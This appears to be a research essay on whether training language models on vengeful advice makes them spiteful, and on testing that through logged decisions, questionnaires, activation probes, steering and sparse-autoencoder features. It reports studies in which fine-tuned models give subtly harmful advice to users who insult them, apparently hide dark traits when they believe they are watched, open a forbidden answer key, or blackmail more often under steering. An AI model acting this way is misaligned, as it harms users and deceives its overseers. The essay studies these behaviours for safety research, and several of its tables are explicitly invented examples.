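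The 20 moral dilemmas were further from the models' training. In half of them, harming someone would prevent something worse. In the other half, the harm was unacceptable even to someone who judges only by outcomes. Models trained on all three traits accepted the harm 71.9% of the time in the first half, up from 49.6%, and 44.3% of the time in the second, up from 22.3%. Both rates rose by about 22 points, so the usefulness of the harm made as much difference as before. The models seem to have become generally less reluctant to harm people, which is closer to callousness than to a wish to hurt them.

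This is a broad change for so little data, but the dilemmas were far from the training data only in topic. The models answered them with a bare choice, much as in training, and Lulla and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models had become so geared to short answers that they were of limited use for anything else. The training items also describe a character outright, as when someone strongly agrees with a statement about manipulating people, whereas a model trained on vengeful advice has to infer what sort of character is speaking.

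Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, tested whether training a model to make certain choices also changes its wording. They described everyday events to two models, offered four reactions, and trained the models to pick a depressive or a paranoid one by outputting a single number. The paranoid reactions followed clinical criteria that include holding grudges, so they are a little closer to spite than most traits in this literature.

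Training on choices alone changed what the models wrote. A Llama model's most likely word after "I feel" was "grateful" when it was trained on healthy choices, with a probability of 0.40, and "tired" when it was trained on depressive ones. Since this kind of training can produce a gloomy or hostile tone in new places, such a tone doesn't prove that a model has learned only a tone. However, the prompts included the paranoid and depressive options in words, and the model may have absorbed some of their mood even though the loss excluded them.

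On a paranoia questionnaire, the Qwen model trained on paranoid choices gave paranoid answers a probability of 0.92, compared with 0.15 after training on healthy choices. The probability was 0.36 after training on random choices and 0.66 after training on negative choices with no clinical basis. General negativity could therefore account for about two-thirds of the increase from 0.15 to 0.92. Studies of spite should likewise compare a model trained on vengeful replies with one trained on bleak replies that recommend no harm.

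These results may be compatible with the fading that Li and colleagues found. Questionnaire items cover friendship, work, money and power, so most questions about how to treat people are fairly close to them. Bad medical advice covers a much narrower range. A trait can be coherent on topics close to the training data and weak on others. The fifty replies are personal but all concern grievances, so they probably cover a range between those two.

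### Retaliation after an insult

*Story Imprinting* (2026) ran an experiment much like the provocation test. It fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 5,900 of them, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the other 100, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who keeps a friendly tone but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The fine-tuned models then talked to simulated users about twelve new situations, in areas such as medicine, coding and home safety.

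The models gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. With rude users, the rate was 0.3% for the original GPT-4.1 and 0.9% for copies trained only on polite stories. In one example, a model gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but recommended bypassing the breaker after the user became insulting.

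The harm spread from stories to chat, from human characters to an AI assistant and from the training situations to new ones, without any angry wording. It didn't appear when nobody provoked the model. The 5,900 polite stories probably helped prevent it in those cases, since they show when not to sabotage. The fifty vengeful replies include no such examples. The models only gave advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would retaliate through a tool such as a calendar.

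One could describe the result as a readiness to harm people who have been rude. By Macé and colleagues' definition, a motive can be spite even if it appears only under some conditions. But the model may have learned only a story pattern in which an insult leads to bad advice.

A second experiment in *Story Imprinting* suggests that the model picked up a disposition, or at least something more abstract than a plot. The helpers in these stories always gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they liked or disliked the work. When researchers offered Kimi-K2.6 a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories about helpers who disliked them. No character had stated the preference or acted on it. The liking also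 extended to logic puzzles, which weren't in the stories.

A third experiment, by contrast, suggests that the assistant can pick up a character's behavior without having a motive for it. In the stories, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and after training, the assistant did this about half the time. The researchers explain both the sabotage and the bees by saying that an insult or a prohibition in a chat puts the model in an internal state similar to the one it was in at that point in a story, so it continues similarly. They note that the persona selection model has difficulty explaining such arbitrary quirks, because they are unlikely to belong to any character known from pretraining.

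Changing the provocation and the means of revenge would help to decide between the two explanations. A model that had learned only to give bad advice after insults should keep doing that and show little other retaliation. A model disposed to hurt rude users should also do so in other ways, such as moving their meetings to an awkward hour, even when this lowered its score. It should probably also retaliate against a user who cheats it politely.

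A model can harm a rude user for reasons other than spite. Kimi-K2.6 gave some harmful advice to rude users even without the training. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that it withdrew safe advice after an insult, apparently giving in because it took the insult as a rejection of the advice. They therefore also tested GPT-4.1 with fixed user messages, and the results were similar.

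The stories also show that a model doesn't copy every character equally. When helpful characters had one quirk and dismissive characters another, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed this preference. If vengeful advice works similarly, a character who gives harmful advice politely might influence an assistant more than one who rants, although a model trained directly on its own replies may be less able to treat the speaker as a separate character. The reversal is a reason to repeat all five tests with a hostile system prompt, which might bring out harm that the default assistant doesn't show.

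### Asking the model about itself

In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-235B on 598 replies that show manipulation, deception and callousness in settings such as workplaces and families, then gave it the Short Dark Triad, a self-report personality questionnaire. The model scored low under standard conditions, but its score rose by 1.04 when they told it that the evaluation was only for internal use and that it could be as honest as possible. The original model, instructed to play someone with dark traits, scored high under both conditions.

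Song and Qi conclude that the training taught the model to present itself deceptively and to hide its dark traits when observed, as a malicious person would. This conclusion has some merit, since the training replies show people deceiving others and contain no questionnaires.

But the wording of the private questionnaire may itself invite darker answers. People often promise confidentiality and ask for complete honesty when they want a confession, and in most texts that begin this way, somebody has something to confess. The model may have learned to write a respectable official assessment and a lurid private one without hiding anything. The role-play comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the instruction to have dark traits applied equally in both conditions. A better control would be to give the original model both wordings with no role to play. A behavioural test could also help,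 since a model that conceals ill will should do more harm in a task such as the calendar when it has reason to think nobody will look at the log.

A model's self-description can also differ from its behaviour without any apparent concealment. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six harmful datasets. They asked each resulting model 150 times whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system, and described both in the prompt. They also asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful reply.

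| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful reply in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security | 0% | 97% |
| Legal | 0% | 92% |

The harm figures overstate how often the models gave harmful replies. A model with a 20% chance of replying harmfully to each question would still do so at least once in ten tries for 89% of the questions. Even so, the security and legal models were about as harmful as the top group and described themselves as aligned every time.

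The same split appeared when the models were asked to pick out their own replies from substitutes. The model trained on risky financial advice identified 99% of its most harmful replies as its own, while the model trained on insecure code identified only 14% of its most harmful replies but 97% of its harmless ones. In half of these models, self-descriptions barely changed along with conduct, as they should have if fine-tuning simply replaced one character with another. A model trained on vengeful advice might well recommend sabotage while still describing itself as kind.

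A model can also describe itself accurately without insight. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious assistant can call itself malicious without any access to its internal states, because such a character would say that.

Ordinary models' answers to personality questionnaires are also a poor guide to how they behave. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about personality and self-control, followed by tasks measuring risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly increased its self-rated agreeableness (a coefficient of 3.95) but had almost no effect on its sycophancy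 (0.03).

Matching the human pattern is a demanding standard, because a model's answers could predict its behaviour consistently but in a different way. Larger models also did somewhat better. For Qwen3-235B, 82% of the links ran in the human direction, the only result clearly above chance, so newer models' self-reports may predict their behaviour better than these models' did. But the finding about agreeableness is a direct warning for research on spite. If a model strongly agrees that it would take a punch so that someone it dislikes would receive two, only its answers to questionnaires may have changed.

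### Measuring a small shift

The alternative is to measure behaviour from outside, but the cause of a change can be unclear. If the share of unfair rotas rises from 4% to 8% after training on furious replies, the increase could come from the anger in those replies, from fine-tuning itself or from chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats this as a calibration problem, like checking a laboratory scale before trusting it.

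The instrument consists of sets of questions about one disposition. One set asks about self-interest, for example whether the model would take more access or influence than a task needs. It has 30 questions, each in six wordings. Another model sorts the answers into aligned and not aligned, and the drift is the change in the share of aligned answers. Kaplan surrounds this with several controls:

- Every model answers everything twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so the measured difference shows how much is noise.
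- The comparison model has also had fine-tuning, on correct answers to the same 6,000 medical questions that the harmful training set answers badly.
- The share of harmful answers in the training data varies from 0 to 100%, which shows how much harmful data it takes to cause a detectable change.
- Some training runs use a second random seed, to see how much the outcome varies from run to run.
- A result of "no change" comes with a bound on how large a change the test could have missed.

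The smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error. For self-interest and for acceptance of human oversight, this was roughly 3 to 11 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many questions. In the invented rota results, such a test would probably detect the 16 points that vengeful advice added on its own. It could easily miss the 4 points that fury added, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that tone has no effect. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would help more than finding a better judge.

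Training on correct medical advice, which served as the comparison, was enough to lower the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests by 19 points. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell by 31 points when the model answered without reasoning first. Hunter and colleagues' neutral fine-tunes had a much smaller effect on the same Qwen model, perhaps because they used 50 examples rather than 6,000. Still, the drop after training on correct advice gives more reason to suspect that some of the compliance they measured after spite training had little to do with spite.

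Qwen's self-interest answers were aligned more often when it reasoned first. When three-quarters of the medical answers in the training data were harmful, its self-interest answers were aligned 30 percentage points less often than the comparison model's if it answered immediately, but only about 1 point less often if it reasoned first. With entirely harmful data, the gap was 43 points without reasoning and 12 points with it. At the three-quarters level, about 256 tokens of reasoning removed most of the gap, and even a string of dots in place of reasoning seemed to remove some of it.

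Kaplan offers three explanations that could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to take effect. Finally, reasoning makes all the models answer well, which leaves less room for differences between them.

Tests of vengeful models should therefore cover both settings. The fifty replies contain no reasoning either, so a model trained on them might draw up an unfair rota when it answers at once but a fair one after reasoning for a few sentences. That would be hard to reconcile with a settled wish to harm people, which should persist through brief reasoning. The opposite could also happen if the model's reasoning grows angrier as it continues.

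The instrument doesn't cover the last two tests on the list. The model answers questions about what it would do, so its answers are still statements about behaviour. Two other models also rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The instrument measured self-interest, not spite, but the same design would work for spite. The dose would be the share of the fifty replies that recommend revenge, and the rest would be constructive replies to the same grievances. Logged decisions about shifts, bookings and bonuses would replace the questions.

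## What the model's internal activations can show

Logged decisions can show that a model trained on vengeful replies harms people more often than one trained on neutral replies, but not always why. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In principle, these could reveal ill will behind a polite reply, or its absence behind a furious one.

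A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for the token, called its activations. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a trait direction is a direction in that space.

### Finding and using a trait direction

The simplest way to find a trait direction is to average the activations for texts that show the trait and subtract the average for texts that don't:

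v = μ₊ − μ₋, with μ₊ = (1/n) Σ h(x),

where h(x) is the activation for text x and the sum covers the n texts that show the trait. μ₋ is the same average for the other texts. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) applies this formula to prompts that ask for an outgoing or a reserved speaker, and takes h from the last token of each prompt.

A probe turns activations into a score. With the direction v, a text's score is

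h · v / |v|,

which is how far the text lies along v. Steering uses the same direction to change what the model does, by replacing h with h + αv while it runs. A larger α strengthens the trait, and a negative one weakens it. A probe can also come from a regression. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) fits characters' personality scores to activations, so it can learn from characters who have a trait only moderately.

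Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated much of this in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A language model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging a trait and the other discouraging it, and the model under study answers the same questions under both. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows their method with 20 questions and five versions of each instruction, and keeps only replies that a judge scores at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the trait and for coherence. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets of replies. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same approach to map 240 traits.

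For spite, the prompts might describe a vindictive assistant and a forgiving one. But a model told to be vindictive will probably also write angrily, and a judge influenced by wording may keep the angriest replies. The resulting direction would then represent both anger and spite.

### A spite direction that mostly measures anger

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, one for fury and one for ill will. The table gives made-up average activations for the four kinds of reply to the user whose analysis was stolen, and each kind's scores relative to the calm, constructive reply.

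| Reply | Fury | Ill will | Score on the raw direction | Score with anger removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, constructive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Furious, constructive | 7 | 1 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Calm, vengeful | 1 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Furious, vengeful | 7 | 4 | 6.7 | 3 |

A researcher who compares only the furious, vengeful replies with the calm, constructive ones gets a "spite" direction of v = (7, 4) − (1, 1) = (6, 3), which weights fury twice as heavily as ill will. The furious but sensible reply therefore scores four times as high on this direction as the calm sabotage plan.

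The remedy is to measure tone separately, using replies that differ only in tone. Here that gives t = (7, 1) − (1, 1) = (6, 0). The researcher then removes the part of v that lies along t:

v′ = v − [(v · t) / (t · t)] t = (6, 3) − (6, 0) = (0, 3).

The new direction ignores fury and gives both sabotage plans the same score.

This works because the furious, constructive replies contained no extra ill will. A model might instead represent anyone who rants as somewhat hostile. If it places those replies at (7, 2.5), the tone direction becomes (6, 1.5), and subtracting it leaves v′ ≈ (−0.35, 1.41). Fury now lowers a reply's score, so the furious sabotage plan scores 1.5 and the calm one 2.9, although both have an ill will of 4. The furious, constructive reply still scores zero, so the measurement misses the ill will that the model attributes to its writer.

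If the two directions are the same, subtraction leaves only noise. This may be nearly true of contempt, which is hard to describe without some wish to see its target humbled. There is evidence that related directions overlap. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) started with nine candidate traits and kept only three (sycophantic, evil and dishonest) as roughly independent.

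The four sets of replies from the proposed tone-and-content experiment would allow a better method. Researchers can subtract the average activation for calm, constructive replies from the average for calm, vengeful ones, which gives a direction for ill will that excludes the difference in tone. They can then do the same with the furious replies. If the two directions differ, the model doesn't represent ill will the same way in both tones, and subtracting a single tone direction can't separate ill will from tone.

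### Anger without ill will

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar subtraction on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the main directions that accounted for half of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral text.

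In one of their test prompts, which resembles the stolen analysis, a coworker has taken credit for the user's project and been promoted for it, and the user wants to scream. The probes linked this prompt to anger, but a vector for "loving" was also active, as it was for all twelve prompts in the set. The anger vector was also active when Claude considered a request to make a game more engaging for young, low-income players who were spending heavily on it. Claude refused, and the anger accompanied an objection to harming people, so a high anger reading doesn't imply a wish to harm.

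Where researchers take the reading also matters. The emotion measured at the last token before Claude's reply correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in the reply, compared with 0.59 for the emotion measured at the end of the user's message. A probe applied to the user's complaint may mostly measure the user's anger. Anger, hostility and frustration also fell into the same cluster when emotions were grouped into ten, so an angry assistant may be hard to tell from a hostile one.

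Spite that never shows in the text would be even harder to detect. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe on dialogues that included characters who hid their emotions. On new dialogues of that kind, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents had little emotional content, and the researchers suspect it had learned quirks of its training dialogues. A probe for hidden spite could pass the same kind of test and still fail on real conversations.

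### Giving both models the same conversation

Even a good probe can be misleading when used to compare two models, because each model's replies become part of its own input on the next turn. If one model writes more calmly, its input becomes calmer too, and the probe's frustration score could fall for that reason alone.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, designed a test to rule this out. They rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers several times in a row, which made its replies sound frustrated and the model more likely to break rules, mainly by opening a forbidden answer key. They then fine-tuned some copies of the model on its own correct maths solutions, narrated in a calm or neutral tone, with or without examples of finding and fixing errors. They fine-tuned other copies on a joyful character or on documents that presented failure in a better light.

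To compare the copies, the researchers gave each one token-for-token transcripts of conversations in which the original model had received seven rejections. The table shows how each copy differed from the original. Frustration readings are in standard deviations, and rejection had raised the original's reading by 1.21.

| Training | Frustration reading | Rule-breaking (percentage points) | Part specific to rejection (percentage points) |
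|---|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions and error-fixing | −0.42 | −18.5 | −3.8 |
| Neutral solutions and error-fixing | −0.31 | −16.3 | +2.0 |
| Calm solutions only | −0.32 | −11.7 | +2.6 |
| Joyful character | −0.66 | −29.2 | −12.5 |
| Documents reframing failure | −1.07 | −39.1 | −18.7 |

All the models processed the same text, so a calmer history can't explain the lower readings. The neutral version also lowered them, so calm narration wasn't necessary. But most of the drop in rule-breaking had little to do with frustration at being rejected, because the copies also broke fewer rules after conversations with no rejections. Only the joyful character and the reframing documents clearly reduced the extra rule-breaking that rejection causes, and both made the model worse at correcting errors.

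Style could still affect the results in one way. They are for the next reply, which each model wrote itself. If the activations were measured over that reply's tokens, calmer wording could lower the reading. Measuring them just before the reply begins would avoid this.

The probe readings predicted rule-breaking, but the tone judge's frustration score did not. The log-odds of rule-breaking rose by 0.27 for each standard deviation increase in the frustration or desperation reading. Steering did not confirm that the state causes the behaviour. Pushing the model towards desperation lowered rule-breaking by 4.0 points, about the same as the 4.2-point drop from pushing it equally far in a random direction. Jhaveri and colleagues used small pushes, so this is weak evidence against a causal role. By contrast, Sofroniew and colleagues steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation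 and raised its rate of blackmail in one scenario from 22% to 72%.

### The same test for spite

The design would carry over to spite with few changes. Researchers could give the original model, a neutral fine-tune and the copy trained on vengeful replies the same two conversations, one about a grievance and one about something neutral. The original model would have written all the assistant's earlier turns, so the vengeful copy would have none of its own rants to read. Each conversation would end with a choice, such as whether to pay £20 to cancel another team's room. The researchers would read the spite direction, with anger removed, at the last token before the reply. Invented results might look like this:

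| Model | Spite reading after a neutral conversation | Spite reading after a grievance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Neutral fine-tune | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Vengeful copy | 0.9 | 2.1 |

After a grievance, the vengeful copy scores 1.8 higher than the original. Any fine-tuning would account for 0.4 of this, judging by the neutral fine-tune. Another 0.5 is specific to vengeful training but also appears in the neutral conversation, which is consistent with a general disposition. The remaining 0.9 appears only after a grievance and could reflect a genre, a vindictive persona that needs provocation, or spite aimed only at wrongdoers.

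The researchers can't decide among those three from the readings alone. They would also need to check whether higher readings go with more paid cancellations, as Jhaveri and colleagues did for rule-breaking.

### Features for toxic and sarcastic characters

A trait direction depends on which texts the researcher chose to compare. Sparse autoencoders start without a particular trait in mind. They are separate, simple networks that learn to rebuild activations from a very long list of features:

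h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

where each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any given token, which encourages each feature to stand for something recognisable. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to study GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model on insecure code and on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. They then found the 1,000 features that had strengthened most on a set of test prompts after this training, and steered the original model with each one. Ten of these features controlled misaligned behaviour most strongly.

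The most powerful feature was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o raised the misalignment score from zero to 57%, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies reduced their misalignment. Several other features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic characters in fiction. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, models trained on obviously wrong advice activated the sarcastic fiction feature more and gave more absurd answers.

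The bad advice seems to have strengthened features for both malicious characters and people who aren't serious. These resemble the two possibilities discussed earlier, a vindictive person and a writer of dramatic advice. A similar analysis of a model trained on vengeful replies could show whether features for cruelty, for advice columns or only for swearing had changed most.

The features also affected different behaviours. The toxic feature made the model recommend illegal actions but left its score for incorrectly ranking job applicants' CVs at zero. A feature for scathing reviews, associated with words such as "pathetic" and "miserable", raised that score to 77%. So a feature that seems to concern only tone can change a decision about people. The incorrect rankings weren't necessarily malicious, though, because a model writing like a scathing reviewer might put the worst applicant first.

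Wang and colleagues found that the toxic feature can also give an early warning. It strengthened substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. If a model were fine-tuned on vengeful advice, an increase in such a feature would be a reason to test it further, but wouldn't show that it had started to harm anyone.

### Steering dark traits in Llama

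The choice of features can determine whether steering changes a model's behaviour or only how it describes itself. *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) reports steering Llama 3.3 70B with two sets of three features. The first set was found by comparing activations for dark and kind answers to 140 questionnaire items, and the second by searching feature labels for words such as "narcissistic". Both sets made the model describe itself as darker on the Short Dark Triad, raising its score from 2.56 to 3.31 with the first set and to 2.96 with the second.

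They also gave the model 12 everyday situations and scored its choices from 1 to 5. The features found through comparison raised the average from 1.38 to 2.15, but the keyword features left it roughly unchanged at 1.33. A feature labelled "spite" might likewise make a model call itself spiteful without changing anything else. However, the comparison method needed longer answers, because short ones such as "strongly agree" produced no useful contrast. Tone can more easily affect the comparison when answers are longer.

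The item closest to spite was about retaliating for a public insult, and its score rose from 2.0 to 3.4. On a separate empathy scale, the score for enjoying others' suffering rose from 1.25 to 2.33. Willingness to deceive didn't change. Scores for exploiting people, such as by reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage, also rose a lot, but that behavior is selfish rather than spiteful. None of the situations required the model to give up anything to do harm.

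Some of the effects of steering may come from disturbing the model. In moral dilemmas where the harm did little good, steering towards the dark features raised acceptance of harm from 20% to 48%, but steering away from them also raised it, to 40%. The increase therefore can't all be due to a darker character.

### Checking that a feature isn't just wording

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tested whether features for five ordinary personality traits depend on particular words. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions, each pair showing a high and a low level of the trait in the same situation. They selected features that were active on many more reactions of one kind than the other, and that changed the model's replies as expected when used for steering. They then had all the reactions rewritten with different vocabulary and sentence structure.

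Before the rewriting, the agreeableness feature was active in 202 high-agreeableness reactions and 45 low-agreeableness ones. Afterward the figures were 224 and 64, so the gap barely changed, from 157 to 160. For neuroticism the gap fell from 274 to 151, which suggests that much of the original gap came from the trait's usual vocabulary. All five features still passed the researchers' threshold of 80.

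The same check for spite would need another step, because a paraphrase of a furious reply is usually still furious. A feature that tracks anger would therefore still activate on it. A study of spite would also have to vary the tone while keeping the harmful plan the same, much as Zhang and colleagues varied the reaction to the same situation.

### A shift that every fine-tune shares

The study of 24 traits by Hunter and colleagues has an appendix on activations, which used an earlier version of their data and a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The researchers didn't compare texts with and without a trait. They gave 50 neutral prompts to the original model and to a copy trained on each trait, and measured how far fine-tuning had moved the average activation:

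d = average of [h_tuned(x) − h_original(x)] over the neutral prompts x.

Much of this movement was the same for every trait. On average, the shared axis made up 52% of each direction's length. If two directions shared only this axis, their cosine similarity would be about 0.52², or 0.27. All 276 pairs had a positive cosine similarity, from 0.09 to 0.84, so no two traits moved the model in opposite directions.

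Hunter and colleagues then removed the shared axis. The activation directions for traits that behave as opposites, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, were still no further apart than those for random pairs (p = 0.68). Of the six factors they had found in the models' behaviour, only empathy appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

That fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning moves a model back and forth along a few personality axes. However, neutral prompts may be a poor test of this idea. A spiteful model and a kind one could give the same answer to a question about kettles, with similar activations, and still respond differently when someone has wronged them. Readings along a spite direction can also mislead. If that direction happens to align partly with the shared axis, the reading will rise after almost any fine-tuning, including training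 on cooperation.

### Traces of the training data

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic also leaves traces of that topic in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models before and after fine-tuning on thousands of random web texts unrelated to the training data. They averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens and added it back to the fine-tuned model as a steering vector. When they asked a steered model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

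A language-model agent with access to these activation traces identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, the model can lower its loss by keeping that theme slightly active all the time.

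All fifty vengeful replies concern wronged people and revenge. After training on them, a model's activations might weakly represent thieves, bosses and retaliation even when it processes a text about gardening. A spite direction built from stories of revenge would pick up this representation because the stories share its subject matter. Steering with the representation would also produce vengeful text. Researchers could therefore mistake a lingering representation of the training topic for a spiteful state that is active everywhere and affects behaviour.

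A copy of the model trained on constructive replies to the same grievances should carry much the same trace of the topic, so comparing the two models would help separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the vengeful advice. Adding unrelated text to the training data also helps. In models trained on false facts, adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples greatly reduced the traces, though it sometimes weakened the learned belief as well. Smaller training sets left fainter traces, so fifty replies may leave a fainter trace than the 40,000 documents used in those experiments.

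Fine-tuning can also leave traces in a model's behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes models trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. These models mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15% of completions, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI. Most of the fine-tuned models tested also became less consistent in their preferences. A model with unstable preferences might accept a loss to harm someone, as a spiteful model would, without any settled wish to do so. One commenter accepts that the loss of consistency may be real but considers the other evidence of damage weak, because some of these models were meant to behave oddly.

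### From a reading to a cause

A high spite reading from a model's activations can show that the model is representing something related to spite at that moment. This is weak evidence about the model's own motives, because a model needs the same kind of representation to understand a revenge story or to recognise and refuse a request for help with revenge. Without a comparison to a neutral fine-tune and a check on topic and tone, a rise in the reading may not even show that the model is representing something related to spite.

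Steering can show that a direction can change choices if equally large pushes in other directions don't have the same effect. Tagliabue and colleagues' pain direction passed a test of this kind. Jhaveri and colleagues report that an equally strong push towards fear didn't make the models choose harm. But steering the original model can't show that fine-tuning used the same direction.

For that, researchers could adapt a technique that Minder and colleagues used to study their traces. They would run the original and vengeful models side by side on the same conversation, and reset the vengeful model to the original's value along one direction only:

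h′ = h_vengeful + [(h_original − h_vengeful) · u] u,

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. Everything else that the vengeful model had learned would stay in place. They would then count how often it paid to cancel another team's room.

If resetting the anger direction stopped the cancellations, the harm would have depended on the anger, even if the model's replies were polite. If only resetting the spite direction stopped them, and the model kept ranting, that would be good evidence that ill will and tone had separate effects on its choices. After the reset, the model should still avoid fees that hurt nobody. Otherwise, the reset might only have changed how it handles costs. If neither reset made a difference, even high readings would not explain why the model had cancelled the rooms.
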